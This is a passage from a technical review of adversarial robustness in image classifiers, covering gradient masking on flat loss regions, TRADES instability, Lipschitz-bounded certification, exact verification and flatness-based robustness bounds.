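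The reset failed on plain one-step training, where the average drifted too, so Pan combined it with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. With this combination, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the reset. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

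### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Using more attack steps does not rule out masking. TRADES trains on the loss

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image and the KL divergence compares the model's predictions before and after the attack. A larger β gives more weight to resisting the attack. The attack tries to increase the divergence, and it needs a noisy start because the divergence has no slope at the clean image.

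Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network from different random seeds, using a ten-step attack. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows the number of unstable runs on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
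|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Small values of β and small batches therefore made masking more likely, as did a high learning rate. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. The number of classes seems to matter too, since only one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable with β = 1 and batches of 256.

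One unstable run had 28.7% accuracy under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack. A stable run with the same settings had 24.4% and 20.3%. Selecting by PGD accuracy would have favored the unstable model, which had about half the stable model's accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much more loss the attack could gain within its budget if the current gradient were accurate everywhere:

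FOSC = ε · Σ|gᵢ| − Σ δᵢgᵢ

Here g is the gradient at the altered image and δ is the change so far. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the gradient is (3, −1). If the attack has changed the two pixels by (0.1, 0.1), FOSC is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because the second pixel has moved the wrong way. At (0.1, −0.1), FOSC is zero and the attack has finished. In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

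This check suits the jagged loss surfaces that Li's team found, but it cannot detect an exact plateau. On a plateau, every gᵢ is zero, so FOSC is also zero, just as it would be if the attack had succeeded. A count of zero gradients should therefore accompany FOSC. Talluri, whose 2026 review lists the TRADES result among five contradictions in robustness research, also uses FOSC to screen models before longer attacks.

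Some runs recovered without intervention after an epoch in which accuracy on clean training images dipped. Li's team imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches after any epoch with a high FOSC. They also did not save the model from such an epoch. The next table gives average results on CIFAR-100.

| Runs | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24.4% | 20.1% | 4.3 points |
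| Unstable | 27.6% | 12.9% | 14.7 points |
| Unstable seeds, with the noise | 24.5% | 20.0% | 4.5 points |

The noise restored almost all of the lost robustness, with little downside because it affected so few batches. Adversarial weight perturbation, which seeks flatter regions in weight space, did not fix the instability. Lowering the learning rate during training was not enough either. With β = 1, all three such runs were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

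### Spiking and quantised networks

A spiking network needs a surrogate gradient twice during adversarial training, once to attack the images and once to update the weights. Designers usually choose the same surrogate for both. If it guides the attack badly, the network trains on weak examples, and a test with the same surrogate will not reveal that they were weak.

Wang and colleagues trained their networks with five steps of PGD and concluded that such attacks fall far short of the inner maximum. Attacks using their adaptive surrogate succeeded on many more images than attacks using the training surrogate. The change of surrogate had less effect on the advantage of one training method over another. The table shows how much three methods reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 compared with plain adversarial training.

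| Training method | Reduction, training surrogate | Reduction, adaptive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with limits on each layer's slope | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial training with a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 14.7 points | 11.4 points |
| TRADES | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |

The methods ranked the same under both surrogates, so the original tests were a reasonable guide to which method was best, though not to how robust the networks were. Most of the sparse-gradient method's advantage remained, but the method deserves some suspicion because sparse gradients could themselves hinder an attack. The surrogate mattered much less for a network that converts each image into random spikes, where the adaptive version raised the success rate only from 60.6% to 62.8%.

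Wang's team did not retrain the networks with the adaptive surrogate, so it is unclear how much a better training attack would help. Training with the adaptive surrogate would also take more time and memory. Training could instead try several surrogates on each image, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* does for testing, with ten PGD steps for each. This could multiply the attack's computation by the number of surrogates.

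In a quantised network, rounding the activations blocks the gradient to the pixels, so the attack used in training needs a surrogate gradient. Rounding the weights blocks the gradient to the underlying full-precision weights, so the weight update needs a surrogate gradient. Blocking the gradient to the pixels can weaken adversarial training. This is probably why an adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding was less robust than one without it.

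### Choices and their costs

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. The table gives the training time and the accuracy under AutoAttack for six of them, averaged over three runs.

| Training attack | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1,996 s | 37.3% |
| One step from a random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% |
| One step with noise beyond the budget | 1,941 s | 47.8% |
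| One step, with a penalty when nearby gradients disagree | 5,612 s | 48.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.3% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 50.5% |

The first row is well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, usually those from before a collapse. They also used weight averaging with the one-step methods, so the last row is the fairer comparison for those methods.

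A noisy start adds almost no training time, and wider noise gained about ten points over the plain one-step attack. An ordinary random start was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Neither kind of noise helps on a wide plateau.

Several attack steps take about three and a half times as much compute as one. They are worthwhile if training must be dependable, but extra steps in a flat region achieve nothing, so a trainer should first check that the attack raises the loss.

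Changing the attack's loss can repair saturation with less computation. The attack can use a margin loss, which adds almost no computation, while the weight update still uses cross-entropy. Label smoothing reduces saturation in the weight update as well. With ten classes and the smoothing of 0.4 that Pan and Yao used, the target probability is 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others. The score gap that minimizes the loss is then ln(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8, far below the 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding begins to remove part of the gradient. But Pan's one-step runs collapsed despite this smoothing, so avoiding saturation is not enough on its own.

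Whatever the training method, the trainer should reserve a different kind of attack solely for checking robustness. One method in the benchmark, which encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs, so at least one run had probably failed in a way that PGD did not reveal. Pan also describes a run that kept a high validation accuracy under PGD after its robustness on test images had collapsed.

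Square Attack suits this check because it doesn't use gradients. With 500 queries for each of 100 validation images, it needs at most 50,000 forward passes, about one for every CIFAR-10 training image, so it is practical to run every few epochs. With 100 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, which is precise enough to reveal a collapse like Pan's but not to apply the eight-point test that Li's team used. Using 1,000 images reduces the error to 1.6 points but takes ten times as much compute.

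## Judging whether a flat region protects the model

A failed attack, however well designed, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof that no small change to an input alters the predicted class gives a lower bound, and when the two bounds are close, the evaluator knows roughly how robust the model is. These proofs do not follow a gradient, so a flat region cannot stall them.

### A guarantee from the steepest slope

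The simplest proof needs only the margin at the input and a slope bound, which most papers call a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin at x is m(x) and never changes by more than L per unit of input change. Then for any other input x′,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖x′ − x‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever the change is smaller than m(x)/L, so no such change can alter the class. If L is valid only within a distance R of the image, the guarantee extends to R or m(x)/L, whichever is smaller.

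L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the region. Model A from the first section has zero slope at the starting point, but its margin jumps from 1 to −1. No finite L is large enough for a jump, so the formula guarantees nothing. Suppose we replace the jump with a ramp, so that the margin stays at 1 up to x = 0.009 and then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 0.011. Now L is 1,000 and the guaranteed distance is 0.001, although the boundary is at 0.01. For model C, whose margin is 1 − 100x, the formula gives 0.01, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

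Sampling gradients cannot supply L, because the slope at a hundred points below 0.009 would be zero every time.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why a flat region makes this guarantee pessimistic. The distance to the decision boundary has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. A margin that is flatter in places grows more slowly than the distance, so dividing it by L underestimates how far away the boundary is. In the ramp example, the plateau makes the guarantee ten times too small.

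A plateau can add to the guaranteed distance if the evaluator can prove how far it extends from the image. A zero gradient at the image is not enough to prove this. If the margin is constant within a distance w of the image, it can start to fall only beyond w, so the guaranteed distance becomes w + m(x)/L. For the ramp, that is 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01, the true distance.

### The guarantee for tropical distance

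We can bound the slope of the tropical layer by hand. The gradient of a tropical distance has two nonzero entries, +1 and −1, so its Euclidean length is √2. The margin is the difference between two such distances, so its slope is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. Kinks do not affect the bound, because the margin is continuous and the bound holds on both sides of each kink.

In the earlier example, the centres were (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), and the input (−1, 3, 0) had a margin of 0.5. No change to the features shorter than 0.5/2.83, or about 0.18, can alter its class. The nearest boundary point, (−0.25, 3, −0.75), is 1.06 away, so the guarantee is valid but covers only about a sixth of the actual distance.

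The input (−0.01, 3, 0) lies on the same plateau and has the same margin and zero gradient. Its guarantee is also 0.18, but the decision boundary is only 0.36 away. The guarantee comes from the margin and the slope bound, so it would be the same if neither point were on a plateau.

For this layer, we can also calculate the plateau's width. The margin at (−1, 3, 0) stays constant until the first feature equals the third, which takes a change of at least 0.71. Adding this to 0.18 gives a guaranteed distance of 0.88. At (−0.01, 3, 0), the plateau's edge is 0.007 away, so the plateau's width adds almost nothing to the guaranteed distance. In a region where two classes tie, the margin is zero, so the slope bound gives a guaranteed distance of zero.

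These distances are in feature space, while an attacker changes pixels. If the earlier layers can magnify a change by up to K times, we must divide the guarantee by K. Pasque and colleagues did not limit K in their networks. Ten layers that could each double a change would give K = 1,024 and reduce the guarantee to 0.00017, less than a twentieth of one brightness level.

### Networks built with small slope bounds

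Multiplying the slope bounds of the individual layers always gives a valid bound for the network, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true bound is 1.

Designers can avoid this by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The product of the bounds is then at most 1. ReLU already has this property, and a linear layer has it if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Brau and colleagues note that such a network can certify its prediction in a single forward pass. If the vector of scores has a slope bound of L in Euclidean distance, the guaranteed distance is m(x)/(√2 · L). The √2 appears because one score can fall while another rises.

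A small bound alone does not show that a model is protected, because a network whose output changes slowly may also have small margins. Training has to increase the margins while keeping the layers within their limits. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier networks of this kind often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 well. Most had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

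LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the signal shrinks little as it passes through the network. Earlier methods kept the matrices orthogonal by recomputing them from other parameters, which took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues update the matrices directly, using an approximation that takes little computation and keeps them nearly orthogonal. They correct the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. This correction matters for the guarantee because if each of 100 layers stretched its input by 1%, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of 2.7.

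They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. With these changes, they trained networks of one to two billion parameters. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and can also certify at a given radius. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 1, it improved by up to 8% over earlier slope-bounded networks.

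An L2 radius of 1 is small for a large photograph. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. The guarantee covers an L∞ change only if its L2 length is within the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an L2 length of 1.74, so a certificate for a radius of 1 does not cover it.

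Certification has other limits. The attention layers in transformers have no simple slope bound, which is one reason LipNeXt uses shifts. A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong prediction can still receive one.

Here is how this approach compares with others.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Effect of a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
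| Adversarial training | None | Attacks throughout training | Can stall the training attack |
| Slope-bounded network | Certain, but often too small | A restricted design | Can make the guarantee smaller than necessary |
| Randomised smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability | Many evaluations per prediction | Does not invalidate it |
| Complete verification | Exact | Computation that can grow exponentially | Does not invalidate it |

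Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the class that the base model predicts most often. It needs only the base model's outputs, so it works even if every gradient is zero. But the robustness guarantee applies to the majority vote, and the base model may still be easy to fool.

### Complete verification

A complete verifier either proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget or produces one. It writes the network and the budget as constraints and passes them to a solver. Each ReLU in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, and once the solver has fixed the state of every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear.

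Consider the earlier margin min(0.5, 0.5 − x), which we can also write as 0.5 − ReLU(x). PGD would stall at x = −0.2, because the ReLU is inactive there. A verifier with a budget of 1 checks two cases:

1. If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0 and the margin is 0.5, so there is no mistake.
2. If the ReLU is active, x lies between 0 and 0.8 and the margin is 0.5 − x. At x = 0.8 it is −0.3, so this is an adversarial example.

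With a budget of 0.6, x could reach only 0.4, where the margin is 0.1, so checking the same two cases would prove the model robust. The verifier does not need a slope at the starting point. The method would also work for a tropical layer, because its maximum and minimum also split into linear cases.

The difficulty is the number of cases. If the budget leaves 30 ReLUs undecided, there are about a billion combinations, although a good solver can rule out many at once. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, by Marro and Lombardi (2023), shows how quickly this limits network size. They used an exact solver to search for the nearest adversarial example for about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the standard ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The experiments took about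 45,000 core-hours, or about five years on a single core, and the solver still did not find a proven optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples.

LipNeXt's largest networks have more than 10,000 times as many parameters. Incomplete verifiers handle networks too large for complete verification by replacing the exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to solve. They can still prove robustness, but they sometimes return "unknown" for an image that is robust.

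Exact distances also let researchers measure how good ordinary attacks are. Marro and Lombardi ran seven methods on each image, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and plain random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example they found. Its distance was on average 4.1% greater than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% greater on CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than one brightness level.

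A varied set of attacks can therefore estimate the distance to the decision boundary very closely. But the networks tested were ordinary or adversarially trained, and none had a layer designed to be flat. The comparison also leaves out images that the solver could not solve, which may have been harder for the attacks too. The same experiment would be worth running on a small tropical network, because it would directly measure how far the boundary is from images on which the Carlini-Wagner attack stalls.

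### Where flatness goes with robustness

Most of the evidence that flatness is useful concerns the weights. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) studied adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They randomly changed the weights by up to half the length of each layer's weight vector and attacked the images again after each change. They measured flatness as the average rise in the loss under attack, so a lower number means a flatter region.

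This measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack on test images. Using the most damaging weight changes instead of random ones lowered the correlation to 0.54. The table lists some of the networks and the share of test images each misclassified under AutoAttack.

| Training | Images misclassified | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 |
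| With adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat regions | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| With the MiSH activation function | 59.8% | 1.56 |

Flatter networks tend to be more robust, but the two properties are only loosely related. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table, yet its error rate was almost ten percentage points higher than that of the network trained with extra data. The MiSH network was less flat than the plain one but slightly more robust.

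Stutz and colleagues explain the correlation through generalisation. The loss surface for test images differs slightly from the one for training images, and they argue that this difference does less harm in a flat region. Flatness would therefore help a network keep the robustness it learned from adversarial training when it sees new images, but it would not replace that training. They do not expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness.

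The measure also depends on a working attack. If PGD stalled on every image, the loss under attack would equal the ordinary loss, and the network could appear both robust and flat. An evaluator therefore has to check that the attack works before interpreting the flatness.

Some measures of flatness change even when the network's predictions do not. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one network without affecting its robustness. Its largest curvature, a common measure of sharpness, fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled them down. Their own measure avoids this problem because it scales each weight change to the size of the layer's weights.

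### A local radius from flat weights

Walter and colleagues tried to derive robustness from flatness. Their argument starts from the last layer, which multiplies the features φ by a weight matrix w. A change to the features has the same effect on the scores as a suitable change to the weights. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, an attacker's small changes to the features should barely affect it either.

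They measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The middle factor depends only on the model's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. It takes the same value whichever of the two classes is correct.

Their bound on the rise in the loss, for an input change of size δ, is

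rise in loss ≤ δ²K²κ / (2r²) + δ³CnK⁶ / (24r³)

Here K is the slope bound of the layers before the last, r is the smallest length of the feature vector, C is the number of classes and n is the number of features. Solving for δ at the largest acceptable rise in loss gives a radius within which the rise should stay below that limit.

Even if this bound were correct, flatness alone could not produce a large radius. As κ falls to zero, the first term disappears but the second remains, so the radius approaches a limit proportional to 1/K². Multiplying K by 10 therefore divides that limit by 100. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

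Their experiments support a modest version of the claim. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which makes the network more or less confident without retraining it, and tracked the loss during a weak attack of 25 small steps. In their example, the loss rose from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant before rising sharply. Images where the loss was flatter tended to have wider regions of nearly constant loss around them, but these regions were too small to prevent misclassification.

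### Flat regions where the model is wrong

With a larger scaling factor, this flatness can make a vulnerable network look robust. Walter and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell to 0%. After they multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, its accuracy under the same attack was 93%, as high as without an attack. But the adversarial examples from the original network fooled the scaled networks every time, so the flatness had protected the network only from an attack that computed new gradients on it.

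The same team also recorded the sharpness at each step of a PGD attack, using four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The sharpness rose as the attack approached the decision boundary, because the model became less certain. Once the attack had crossed the boundary, the loss kept rising but the sharpness fell almost to zero, as the attack reached a flat region where the model was confidently wrong.

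This follows from the formula for κ, which is small wherever the model is confident. An evaluator therefore cannot judge a prediction by the flatness around it. A correctly classified image and an adversarial one may both lie in flat regions, with a narrow sharp region between them.

An earlier paper by the same team, *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), tested adversarially trained networks. The attack reached the flat region later in networks trained at small budgets. In networks trained at budgets above 5/255, an attack with a budget of 12/255 and 20 steps stayed in sharp regions. A stronger attack, with twice that budget and 50 steps, could still push some adversarially trained networks into flat regions where the prediction was wrong, as we would expect if training had moved the boundary further away. Attacks on three language models rarely reached a truly flat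 region.

Walter and colleagues also found that a threshold on sharpness could separate ordinary images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, a result they call preliminary. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to stop at a misclassified image with ordinary sharpness, so the detector would need a test against that attack.

### The missing first-order term

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Vicente Opazo argues that the local bound is wrong as well as loose. The rise in a loss has a first-order part, from its slope, and a second-order part, from its curvature. Walter and colleagues dropped the first-order part because training had reached a minimum. But training minimises the average loss over all the examples, so the slopes of the individual losses cancel out at that minimum, and each one can still be far from zero.

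Opazo gives an example with one feature and two classes. All three training inputs are at x = 1, and two are labelled class 1 and the other class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is −1/3 for each class 1 input and 2/3 for the class 0 input, so the three slopes add up to zero.

Moving an input of class 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows. If the largest acceptable rise is 0.0001, the bound gives a safe radius of 0.03, but this change of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than 0.0001.

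The predicted class does not change in this example, since class 1 still has a probability of about 0.67 at x = 0.99. But the counterexample disproves the guarantee about the loss, so the formula cannot be used as a certificate.

Opazo also tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images each, changing the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table compares the actual rise in loss with the curvature term from the published bound and with a repaired bound. The last two columns are medians.

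| Change, relative to feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the curvature term | First-order term divided by curvature term | Repaired bound divided by actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

These tests leave out the published bound's third-order term, so they do not test the complete formula. The missing term matters most for the smallest changes, where a local guarantee should work best. The worked example includes the term.

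The repaired bound keeps the slope:

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change to the features, g is the gradient of this image's loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. If ε is the largest acceptable rise, the guaranteed radius is

2ε / ( ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2) )

In the one-feature example, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so a limit of 0.0001 gives a radius of 0.00043 instead of 0.03. The repaired formula can also estimate how far the input can move before the class might change. With two classes, the class might change once the loss reaches ln 2, which is 0.288 above its value at x = 1. The formula then gives a radius of 0.990, close to the true distance of 1.

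To turn this into a guarantee about pixels, the evaluator still has to divide by a slope bound for the earlier layers, the same requirement that made the tropical guarantee so small. The repaired bound also becomes looser as the change grows. For changes of 1%, the median bound was 38 times the actual rise.

Opazo's other objection is that κ depends on how the software stores the model. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the scores equally, so every probability stays the same, but it changes ‖w‖² and can make κ as large as we like. Choosing one class as the reference and setting its weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles κ on average compared with weights centred on zero. Two copies of the same classifier can therefore receive different radii, although this does not make a bound invalid. The repaired bound avoids the problem by using only differences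 between weight vectors.

Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The objection applies to their derivation and does not affect their experiments with scaled networks or with flat regions where the model is wrong. A bound of this type can also be useful in training even if it does not certify robustness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* keeps the first-order term in its training loss, and networks trained with that loss resisted attacks better.

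### Whether a difficult search can protect a model

A defender might accept that adversarial examples exist but argue that no attacker could find one in a reasonable time. Most encryption works this way, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier can have this kind of protection.

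Their construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient method can sign a new message, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true. The construction works as follows:

1. Start with a classifier that has adversarial examples.
2. Attach a short signature to every genuine input.
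3. Build a new classifier that checks the signature first. If it is invalid, the classifier rejects the input, and otherwise it returns the old classifier's answer.

An attacker who alters the input now needs a valid signature for the altered version. Such a signature exists, and it is short, so swapping it in for the old one changes only a few entries. An attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible signature, but an efficient attacker would have to forge it.

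The classifier also needs the public key, so Garg and colleagues create a new key pair for every input and attach the public key to the input. They store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that an attacker would need more changes than the budget allows to substitute a different key. They also give a version that never rejects an input. An efficient attacker almost always fails against this version, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time.

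The signature check is flat almost everywhere because it outputs only "valid" or "invalid". Forging a signature is difficult because the secret key is not in the model, not because the check is flat. Suppose the classifier instead required the last pixel to equal the sum of all the others, modulo 256. The gradient would be just as useless, but an attacker could read the rule, alter the image and recalculate the last pixel.

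An ordinary plateau is more like the pixel rule. The weights fully determine its shape, and an attacker with full access can read them. In the earlier example of a model that errs only when 100 pixels have all risen by more than 0.01, random search has almost no chance of finding an error, but an attacker who reads that condition in the model can raise all 100 pixels at once.

Garg and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If attackers with unlimited computing power can fool a classifier more often than efficient attackers can, and inputs for the task are easy to generate, then it must be possible to generate problems that are hard to solve on average but whose solutions are easy to check. A defender who claims that a plateau hides its adversarial examples from every efficient attacker is therefore making a claim similar to a cryptographic one, and a few failed attacks are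 weak evidence for it. The paper leaves open whether image classifiers can have this protection without signatures.

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP. This may seem to favour the defender. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. We can build a network that changes its answer only when its inputs make the formula true, so finding an adversarial example means finding inputs that satisfy the formula.

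This worst-case result shows that some networks would be hard to attack, but not that training produces such networks or that a flat layer makes a network hard to attack. On the images that Marro and Lombardi's solver could handle, the closest result from their seven ordinary methods overestimated the distance by only a few per cent on average.

Their other main result favours the attacker. Finding weights that make a network robust, even for one image, belongs to a class of problems researchers believe is harder still. The defender has to find weights that withstand every change the attacker could make, when a single successful change is enough for an attack. This too is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out training robust networks in practice.

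One proposed defense runs an attack at prediction time. Before returning an answer, the system attacks the input and flags it if a change within the budget would alter the class. Suppose someone has turned an image x into an adversarial example x′ within that budget. The original x is just as close to x′ and has a different class, so an exact attack on x′ will find a class change. The system will also flag genuine images near the boundary, which a person or a slower model can examine.

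The guarantee holds only if the attack is exact, and exact attacks are practical only for small networks. If PGD replaces the exact attack, a plateau around x′ could stall the check, and the system would return the wrong class without a warning.
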